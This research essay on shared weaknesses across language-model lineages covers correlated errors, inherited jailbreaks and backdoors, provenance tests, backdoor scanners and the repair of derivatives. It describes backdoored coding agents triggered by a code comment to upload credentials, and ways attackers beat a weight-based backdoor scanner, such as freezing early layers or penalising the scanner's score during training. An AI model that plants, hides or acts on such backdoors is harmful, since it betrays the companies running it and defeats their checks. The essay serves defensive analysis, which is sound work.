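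Research on forecasting offers similar evidence, though it is weaker than it first appears. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, to estimate the probabilities of 568 events with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are effectively one forecaster with some noise.

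The correlation between the models' errors exaggerates how much bias they share. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so any two forecasters' errors on the same event include the same outcome. Suppose half the events happen, and two people pick probabilities at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. Their errors would have a correlation of 0.86, although they have no bias in common. A better sign of shared bias is that all three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

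### The problem of choosing a baseline

All these results depend on how much agreement we should expect from independent models. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) argue in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that there is no single right answer. Garg had worked on the earlier monoculture papers with Kim, and Raghavan with Kleinberg.

Two models can fail together more often than their accuracy predicts just because some questions are harder than others. For example, two models might never miss the easy half of a test and each independently miss 20% of the other half. Each model would then fail on 10% of the questions overall, so a baseline that uses only accuracy would predict that both fail on 1% of them. Both would actually fail on 2%.

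Jo and colleagues adjusted for this with item response theory, a method from educational testing. The probability that a model answers a question correctly is

Φ(aθ + d)

where θ is the model's ability, d is how easy the question is, a is how well the question separates strong models from weak ones, and Φ converts the total into a probability. They applied this to the same two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. Most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

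The adjustment can also hide real correlation. When Jo and colleagues analysed only OpenAI's models, they found almost no excess correlation among them, because any question that all the models missed counted as a hard question. After they added models from other companies, they found that the OpenAI models were correlated.

A study that tested only derivatives of one base model could mistake an inherited fault for a difficult input. Researchers need unrelated models for comparison, just as they do when testing whether jailbreaks transfer.

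The choice of baseline matters less to a company that only wants to know how often its checker will miss a mistake. In the example above, both models fail on the same 2% of questions, whatever the reason. But the reason determines whether a checker built on a different base would do better. If both models fail because the questions are hard, changing the base might not help.

### How many attacks does it take to break a group of models?

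An attacker looks for one input, or a few, that works on as many systems as possible, so correlations measured on ordinary questions could badly understate the danger.

Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, measure how much a group of models shares weaknesses. They estimate the smallest number of different attacks that together break a chosen fraction of the group, then divide by the number of models in it. A low score means that the models share weaknesses. For a group of eight models, the score is 1/8 if one attack breaks them all and 1 if each model needs its own attack.

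They applied this to harmful requests that models should refuse. They tested the original models, then tested them again after fine-tuning them on answers from DeepSeek-R1, and again after fine-tuning them on answers from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of attacks needed to break every model in the group.

| Group | Original models | After training on R1's answers | After training on Claude's answers as well |
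|---|---|---|---|
| Six models (five Qwen, one Llama) | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |

Training on the same teacher's answers reduced the number of attacks needed in both groups. But fine-tuning can also weaken each model's refusals, which would make a single attack more likely to work on several models. In a third group, of ten small models, the estimated score for breaking 85% of the models fell by 15.0%, while the average model's resistance to attack fell by only 5.3%, so individual weakening may not explain the whole drop. Repeating the test with models trained on different teachers would help settle this.

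Of the original groups, the mostly Qwen group needed 0.54 attacks per model and the mixed group needed 0.68. This is weak evidence about the effect of a shared base, because the groups also differ in size and in other ways, and the Qwen models may have separate weights. Running the same test on 20 derivatives of one checkpoint and on 20 models derived from different checkpoints would measure that effect much better.

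### What turns a shared flaw into a mass failure?

Four things have to happen before a flaw in a base model harms many people at once:

- The flaw survives in the derivatives. Survival rates range from nearly zero to nearly 100% in the experiments on jailbreaks and backdoors.
- The input that sets it off reaches many of the systems.
- The surrounding safeguards, such as filters, limited permissions or human approval, fail to stop it.
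- The resulting action does harm. A rude answer from a chatbot matters less than an agent sending away a company's passwords.

Suppose companies run 10,000 derivatives of one base model, and a flaw in the base survives in 40% of them. The input that triggers it reaches 5% of those, safeguards miss it 30% of the time, and 10% of the missed cases do serious harm. The result is six harmful failures. If an attacker finds a way to reach 50% of the flawed systems instead of 5%, the result is 60.

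AI agents make it easier for an attacker to reach many systems because they read material that anyone can publish. Zhan and colleagues used a code comment to make backdoored agents upload credentials. If an attacker put a similar comment in a popular software package, coding agents at thousands of companies might read it in the same week. Each backdoored agent would act on its own company's files without communicating with the others. They would fail together because they share the backdoor and read the same text.

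A trigger could also be a date or a news headline, which many systems would encounter at about the same time. Even without an attacker, the launch of a product with a glitch token in its name could cause wrong answers in many derivatives on the same day.

Agents can also behave alike when their base model has no flaw. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes how agents from different firms may adopt similar strategies if they have similar foundation models and overlapping training data. An investigator who looked only for communication between the agents would find none. To recognise the common cause, the investigator would need to know which base model each agent came from, and companies often don't publish that.

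Insurers care whether systems fail together because many claims at once can ruin them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) separates losses from a single point of failure, losses that rise together because of an outside trigger, and losses from interactions between agents. It counts dependence on a handful of model providers as a single point of failure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses the same term for faults in widely used models, which can affect every application that depends on them.

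Open-weight models are less exposed to one cause of simultaneous failure, an outage at the provider. If a company that hosts a closed model goes offline, all its customers lose access. A downloaded copy of Qwen3-8B would keep working if Alibaba's servers went down, but it would also keep any flaw it had when it was downloaded.

### Faults that have spread through real lineages

The experiments on inherited jailbreaks and backdoors were done in laboratories, so they don't show whether an inherited flaw has ever made many deployed systems fail at once. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) examines real models on the Hub, but mostly for a different kind of fault. It starts with 16,977 models that a security company's scanner had flagged as unsafe. Many of the flags concerned pickle, an old format for storing weights. Loading a pickle file can run code hidden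 inside it.

Of the flagged models, 136 had at least one listed derivative. Together they had 419 derivatives, which had been downloaded 22,963 times. The scanner had also flagged 43 of the derivatives. One flagged sentiment classifier had 24 derivatives, only four of which had switched to a safer file format.

This shows that unsafe files can persist along a lineage, but inheritance accounts for few of the flags. Of the 3,765 flagged models with a listed parent, fewer than 2% had a parent that was also flagged. The true share could be higher because the scanner hadn't checked some models, including most of the sentiment model's derivatives.

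The fault is also inherited differently from a jailbreak or a backdoor in the weights. When a developer loads a model, fine-tunes it and saves the result, the new file normally contains the weights but no extra code from the old one. A derivative is therefore more likely to inherit the risky format than any malicious code in the original file. Adapters are an exception, because their users still have to load the original file.

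Nguyen and colleagues counted where the flagged models appeared but did not count how many attacks succeeded. Their study shows exposure to a fault, but neither it nor the laboratory experiments document a mass failure.

### The case for sharing a base

A shared base also has security benefits. Schneier argued that one operating system secured by experts is far safer than two maintained by less skilled staff, and that it can make sense to rely on a single system and protect it well. For language models, the argument is that a popular base attracts more testing than thousands of obscure ones would, and that small developers can build on safety training they couldn't afford to do themselves.

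A workshop for the US Air Force reached a similar conclusion about desktop computers. Its report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Fred Schneider, 2008), distinguishes attacks that exploit configuration mistakes from attacks that exploit errors in the software itself. Giving every computer the same expert configuration prevents many attacks of the first kind, which the participants believed were more common, but it makes the second kind more damaging because one error then affects every machine.

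The workshop proposed keeping the standard software but varying its details automatically. Windows Vista, for example, could place parts of the operating system at random locations in memory, so an attack written for one layout would usually crash the program instead of taking control of it. Fine-tuning also varies a model's details, and it stops some attacks. But developers don't choose those changes to block attacks, and attackers can design prompts and backdoors to survive them.

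More scrutiny helps only if people find the flaws and act on the warnings. Testers can find jailbreaks in a popular base by trying many prompts, but they could easily miss a backdoor if they don't know its trigger. Public warnings also don't always change what developers do. Nguyen and colleagues found 3,757 of the flagged models in 5,040 GitHub projects. When they looked at common patterns of use, they saw no sign that developers had checked where the models came from. Some of those projects used a flagged model only for testing, so fewer are at real risk.

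Different safeguards can make systems that share a base fail much more independently. Suppose an input triggers the same flaw in 1,000 derivatives, and each company has a filter that stops it 90% of the time. If the filters fail independently, about 100 systems fail. If every company uses the same filter, there is a 10% chance that all 1,000 fail and a 90% chance that none do. The average number of failures is the same, but only the shared filter creates a realistic chance of total failure. Companies that share a base therefore have a good reason to use different filters and to avoid building them on that base.

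Using several bases involves a similar trade-off. Suppose 1,000 systems share one base, and each year there is a 5% chance that someone exploits a flaw that disables them all. If the systems are instead divided equally among four bases, each with its own independent 5% risk, the average number of failures stays at 50 a year. The chance of losing all 1,000 falls to about 1 in 160,000, but the chance of losing at least 250 rises from 5% to 18.5%. The two arrangements may be about equally good for chatbots that answer questions about shopping, but four bases are much safer for systems that are supposed to take over from each other in an emergency.

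## Can a weakness be found and fixed for a whole lineage?

Developers can sometimes find and fix a weakness in one model, but repairing a whole lineage is much harder. Tests can often identify a model's base, but backdoor scanners catch only some kinds of backdoor, and it is still unclear why the defence that best blocked inherited jailbreaks works. Publishing a repaired base model also doesn't fix the copies that people have already downloaded.

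### Working out who is affected

Suppose someone finds a flaw in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and wants to warn everyone who built on it. The easiest place to look for derivatives is the Hub, where uploaders can name a model's base in a tag. Only 22% of the flagged models in Nguyen and colleagues' study named a parent, but some of the others may not have one, so we can't tell how many tags are missing. Searching the tags would also miss private derivatives, which have no Hub page.

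A model's outputs can also reveal its origin, because models with a common ancestor tend to continue a text in the same way. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* uses this to pick a model's ancestors from a list of candidates. The researchers give the model and every candidate the same unfinished sentences and measure how much each candidate's predictions of the next token differ from the model's. They then repeatedly shuffle these differences among the candidates to test whether the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain. If it is, they move it to a list of likely ancestors and repeat the test on the rest until no candidate passes.

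In tests with 50 candidates, two of which were true ancestors, the final list included both 96% of the time and averaged 2.1 models, so wrong additions were rare. But the models had at most 3 billion parameters, and the researchers picked the other 48 candidates at random from unrelated models. It would probably be harder to distinguish a true ancestor from a sibling model with similar training, or from a teacher whose answers the target had learned to imitate.

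Li, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Witness Overlap*, ran an older output test on 160 true pairs of a base model and its derivative, and on 2,400 false pairs. The test recognised 91.25% of the true pairs, and 99.32% of the pairs it flagged were real, which works out at 146 correct matches and one false alarm.

A search of the whole Hub would produce many more false alarms. At the same rates, screening a million models for 2,000 derivatives of one base would give about 1,825 correct matches and 400 false ones. The number of false matches is very uncertain because it is based on a single error. It could plausibly be as low as ten or higher than 2,000.

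The main method in *Witness Overlap* uses weights to work out which of two models came first, which similarity doesn't show. It relies on a third model from the same lineage as a "witness". Different fine-tunes of one parent usually change its weights in nearly unrelated directions, so the directions from the parent to two of its children are almost at right angles. The directions from one child to the parent and to the other child are much closer together, because both involve undoing the first child's changes.

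The cosine of the angle measures this, with 0 for a right angle and 1 for the same direction. Let ρ be the cosine between the two children's changes, and let λ be the size of the first child's change divided by the size of the witness's. Then

cosine seen from the parent = ρ

cosine seen from the child = (λ − ρ) / √(λ² + 1 − 2λρ)

The method chooses the model with the lower cosine as the parent. If ρ = 0 and λ = 1, the two cosines are 0 and 0.71, so the choice is easy. The rule fails when ρ is larger than λ/2, which can happen if the child was fine-tuned much more lightly than the witness. With ρ = 0.1 and λ = 0.1, the parent's cosine is 0.1 and the child's is 0, so the method would choose the child.

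On 176 language models from 16 lineages, the method chose the right parent in 95.3% of decisions. It identified the base in 15 of the 16 lineages, and a variant that compares only the main directions of change identified all 16. It had more difficulty telling a parent and child from two siblings, scoring 82.4% where guessing would score 50%. The results were scored against the Hub's records, so any errors in those records affect these figures.

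This method needs the weights, so outsiders can't use it on a product that a company offers only through a website. Output tests work on such products, but attackers can use them too. An attacker can compare a product with a few dozen popular bases, download the closest match and look for weaknesses in private. Hiding the base therefore gives a company little protection from anyone who can query its model.

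### Scanning for backdoors

Ideally, developers would find a backdoor before building anything on the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a scanner that looks for the trigger in a fine-tune's weights without running the suspect model. The scanner needs the suspect model's weights, a trusted copy of its base and about five clean fine-tunes of that base.

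It first subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's, which leaves the differences that fine-tuning made. For each token k in the vocabulary, it calculates how strongly those differences act on the token in the early layers:

s(k) = |ΔW x(k)|

Here ΔW is the difference in a weight matrix, and x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that matrix. These raw scores are misleading because some tokens score highly in every fine-tune of the same base. In two unrelated clean fine-tunes, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. The scanner therefore compares each token with its own usual score:

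z(k) = (s(k) − average in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

Suppose one token scores 9 in the suspect model, against a clean average of 8 and a standard deviation of 1, so its z-score is 1. Another token scores only 4, but its clean average is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so its z-score is 6. The second token is much more likely to be part of a trigger.

Khilar tested the scanner on backdoors that made a model agree with a user's wrong answers about capital cities. In all 14 ordinary cases, across two small models, the top-ranked token was part of the trigger. Khilar had fixed most of the procedure before running these tests, so tuning alone doesn't explain the result.

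Attackers who know how the scanner works can beat it:

- Some left the first six layers unchanged while planting the backdoor. The scanner still found the trigger in 12 of 14 cases because it also reads a few later layers.
- Others left the first 13 layers unchanged and then added small changes to disguise this. The scanner failed in all 16 cases. When the added changes were random noise, the backdoor kept working perfectly.
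- The most direct attack penalised the model during training for a high scanner score. The scanner failed on both triggers at all four penalty strengths, again with no loss to the backdoor.

In the last attack, the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places the scanner reads, but another token had the highest score overall. Reporting several candidates might therefore catch the trigger. Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause.

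The scanner can also detect whether a model has any backdoor without identifying the trigger. After a correction for different training settings, it raised no false alarms on six clean models. With so few models, a scanner that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them.

These results may not apply to larger models. The largest model tested had 0.5 billion parameters, and Khilar cites another weights-only detector that did worse on larger models. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, its score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

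This scanner's biggest limitation for a whole lineage is that it can't check the base model. If the base has a backdoor, both the suspect model and the trusted model contain it, and the subtraction cancels it out. The scanner is better suited to a developer who trusts Qwen's weights but wants to build on a stranger's fine-tune of them.

*Patronus* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) scans the base model itself for backdoors. It requires the model's full weights and a small set of clean texts, but no trusted model for comparison. The method relies on a common way of planting lasting backdoors, in which the trigger replaces a text's normal representation with a fixed one.

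In a backdoored version of BERT, different texts containing the same trigger had an average similarity of 0.99, compared with 0.69 for clean texts. The similarity between clean texts and triggered ones was only 0.08. In a clean model, adding the same kind of word hardly mattered, and the similarity was 0.97.

The scanner searches for words that produce this pattern. Once the scanner confirms a trigger, software can block inputs that contain it, and the developer can retrain the model to ignore it. Zhao and colleagues report that the scanner found at least 98.3% of backdoors across 15 models, and that the defences reduced the attack success rate to about that of a clean model.

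This approach suits a lineage because fine-tuning changes the weights but not the word that sets off the backdoor. If the publisher of the base model finds a trigger word, every company with a derived model can block it.

But the search assumes that the trigger is a word and that it has this dramatic effect on the text's representation. Wen and colleagues' length trigger involves no particular word. For words made of several tokens, the search uses a list of 7,000, which might not include the company name in Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger. A backdoor that makes an agent add one bad command to otherwise normal work might not produce the same pattern.

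A clean scan can't rule out every backdoor. Khilar cites mathematical proofs that an attacker who sets the weights directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient inspection. The proofs cover certain simple networks and image models, so they don't prove this for language models, but they give little reason to expect a perfect scanner.

### Protecting a derivative from inherited jailbreaks

A company can try to protect its derivative even if nobody repairs the base. Tan and colleagues tested six existing defences and one of their own, PGP-Guard, against their PGP attack. The table shows the transfer success rate (TSR), the share of prompts that worked on both the base and the fine-tune. The last column gives the average across all eight bases.

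| Defence | How it works | Llama-2-7B-chat | Eight bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 69.6% | 75.9% |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks text that looks unnatural | 69.6% | 75.9% |
| In-context defence | Puts examples of refusals before each prompt | 67.4% | 70.1% |
| Self-reminder | Adds an instruction to behave safely | 64.8% | 69.6% |
| Safety examples | Adds 1,000 refusals to the fine-tuning data | 66.6% | 64.9% |
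| Intent-aware training | Adds 1,000 examples about users' intentions | 58.8% | 59.7% |
| Circuit breaker | Trains an adapter to disrupt unsafe behaviour | 54.6% | 58.6% |
| PGP-Guard | Secretly rewrites the base before fine-tuning | 18.2% | 26.1% |

The perplexity filter stopped none of PGP's prompts because they read like fairly natural text. The other existing defences helped a little, and those that involved training generally did better than those that only added text to the prompt.

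PGP-Guard looks far better, but it is hard to see why it should work. It makes two changes to a private copy of the base. The first reorders the hidden units inside each layer's feed-forward block, which computes

W₂ f(W₁x)

(leaving out some constants). Shuffling the rows of W₁ and the columns of W₂ in the same way doesn't change the result at all. The second change rescales numbers in the attention part of each layer, for example by turning a query q and a key k into aq and k/a, whose product is still qk. The company keeps the shuffles and scaling factors secret, then fine-tunes the rewritten copy.

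The rewritten copy gives the same output as the base for every input, so any jailbreak that works on one must work on the other. The hidden states that PGP uses are also the same, because the two changes cancel out within each layer. Any protection must therefore come from a difference in what happens during fine-tuning. According to Tan and colleagues, a model fine-tuned from the copy has different internal representations from the public base, so an attacker who studies the base is studying the wrong model.

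Reordering can't cause such a difference. If we reorder a weight matrix, its gradient is reordered in the same way, and AdamW calculates each weight's update separately. After every step, the reordered model is therefore still a reordered copy of the model that ordinary fine-tuning would have produced, apart from rounding errors, and the same jailbreaks should work on both.

Rescaling could change the effect of fine-tuning, because AdamW tends to move each weight by a similar amount whatever the size of its gradient. Suppose a = 10 and each step moves a weight by 0.00001. That step in aq changes q by 0.000001, while the same step in k/a changes k by 0.0001. Fine-tuning would then move some parts of the model ten times as far as usual and others a tenth as far. With large enough factors, the result might differ enough from an ordinary fine-tune to spoil an attack.

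Other results in the paper make this explanation less convincing. PGP's TSR barely changed when the researchers varied the learning rate on one base. The protected fine-tunes also performed about as well as unprotected ones on their normal tasks, scoring 29.3% compared with 28.3% on mathematics and writing valid Python 80.0% of the time compared with 83.1%. It would be surprising if such similar models differed so much in their vulnerability to jailbreaks.

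Alternatively, the rewriting may have changed the base's behaviour by accident. Llama and similar models rotate pairs of numbers in each query and key to keep track of word order. Rescaling leaves the model's behaviour unchanged only if both numbers in a pair get the same factor, but the paper's formulas leave out the rotation. If the software also left it out, the rewritten copy would have behaved differently from the base before fine-tuning began. Comparing the two models' outputs at that point would show whether this happened.

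Testing the two changes separately would also help, since reordering alone should leave the TSR at about 69.6%. Tan and colleagues report only their combined effect.

They did test an attacker who knows the method but has to guess the secret. The attacker rewrites the base with random shuffles and factors, fine-tunes the rewritten model and uses it to prepare the attack. The best of ten guesses produced TSRs between 21.6% and 38.1%, depending on the base and the task, and each guess took about 12 hours of GPU time.

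This test isn't very demanding. A stronger attacker could look for prompts that work on many differently rewritten copies at once, as Schaeffer and colleagues did with images that worked on eight related models. Tan and colleagues also acknowledge that someone with the protected model's weights could closely approximate the secret.

PGP-Guard is therefore unsuitable for derivatives whose weights are public. The base model's publisher can't apply it for everyone either, because attackers could download the rewritten version too. Each company would have to rewrite the base privately and then repeat its own fine-tuning.

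### Does a fix reach existing copies?

Downloaded weights don't update themselves, so a repaired Qwen3-8B would leave every existing fine-tune and quantized copy unchanged.

Nguyen and colleagues' study shows how widely flawed models can spread, although most of its flags concern unsafe files rather than learned behaviour. The researchers examined how developers used 289 of the flagged models. Of these, 237 had flaws that could let hidden code run when someone loaded the file, 59 had flaws that could take effect while the model was running, and none was flagged for a backdoor.

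The flagged models together appeared in 5,040 code repositories and 1,239 apps on the Hub, and in repositories that produced 185 software packages. The sentiment classifier with 24 derivatives was in 449 of the repositories and 82 of the apps. Five repositories distributed it inside container images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. Deleting the original from the Hub would not remove those copies.

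About half of the 419 known derivatives were built on four flagged models. Contacting the people who built on those four would reach a large share of the affected developers, at least among those whose models list a parent.

Warnings about the flagged models were already public, but developers could easily miss them while writing code. Tools for ordinary software, such as Dependabot, check a project's components against a database of known flaws and alert its developers. Nguyen and colleagues say that equivalent tools for AI models are missing or immature. They propose vulnerability records that software can read and pass from a base model to its derivatives, along with warnings when someone downloads a flagged model.

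Records of learned weaknesses would have to be more tentative. A scanner can check whether a derivative still uses an unsafe file format, but a record of a jailbreak or backdoor in the base model could only list a derivative as possibly affected, with advice that its developer test it.

Some security advice also slows the spread of fixes. Hugging Face recommends that developers pin a model, so that their software always loads the same version. Pinning protects them if someone later tampers with the model, but their software also keeps loading a flawed version after the publisher has released a repaired one.

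Developers can guard against unsafe files, unlike learned weaknesses, by fixing the software that loads them. Nguyen and colleagues found 553 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way that matched its known flaw. In 261 of them, the developer had disabled an available safety setting or left it out. Many programs rely on the same few loading functions, so safer default settings could protect every project that installed the update. This wouldn't work for a jailbreak or a backdoor in the weights, because loading software can't recognise the harmful behaviour.

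Redistributed copies make a recall even harder. Nguyen and colleagues didn't count re-uploads of the same weights, but The AI Wire's figures suggest that they are common, since people outside Qwen made nearly all the GGUF conversions of its models. If Qwen withdrew a model, those conversions would stay online until their uploaders or Hugging Face removed them, and anyone with a copy on a private machine could keep using it.

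### Repairing the base, the derivatives or the inputs

Repairing the base model is the most efficient way to protect future derivatives, because the publisher does the work once. Developers of existing derivatives would normally have to repeat their fine-tuning on the repaired base, which is quick for a lightly fine-tuned model but could take much longer for a heavily trained commercial one.

A developer may be able to update a fine-tuned model without repeating the fine-tuning. If fine-tuning changed the old base's weights from θ to θ + τ, the developer could add the same τ to the repaired weights. This would be especially easy with a LoRA adapter, which stores τ separately, so users could load it on the repaired base. But the combination might work less well, and τ might undo part of the repair, so the developer would need to test for both.

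A company can also repair its own derivative without waiting for the publisher. If it knows a backdoor's trigger, it can retrain the model to ignore the trigger. If it doesn't, long fine-tuning on varied data may weaken the backdoor. But every company has to repeat this work, and nobody is likely to do it for abandoned models. Even a repair that doesn't change the weights may not carry over to a fine-tuned model. For example, a developer has to rebuild Tang and colleagues' table of substitutes for glitch tokens after fine-tuning.

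Filtering inputs is usually the quickest option. It needs no retraining, and one filter can protect a whole lineage if the harmful input is easy to recognise, as forged control tokens and known trigger words are. Jailbreaks are much harder to filter because attackers can keep rewording them. Khilar thinks planting one trigger probably makes close variants of it work too, so a filter for a trigger may need to block those as well.

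| Approach | Who has to act | Most useful for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the base | The publisher, then developers of existing derivatives | Future derivatives | Existing copies keep the flaw |
| Repair a derivative | Each developer | Important systems already in use | Everyone repeats the work |
| Filter inputs | Each company that runs a model | Known triggers and forged control tokens | Reworded attacks can get through |

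Each step of a repair campaign leaves some models unrepaired. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a model derived from a flawed base. Investigators identify and warn 91% of them, 60% of those companies act on the warning, and the repair works 90% of the time. The campaign then fixes about 490 models, and about 510 still have the flaw.

Those 510 make it risky to publish the details. Companies can't filter a trigger they don't know, but announcing it would let attackers use it against everyone who hadn't acted. Software developers often warn affected companies privately before announcing a flaw, but the publisher of an open-weight model may not know who those companies are.
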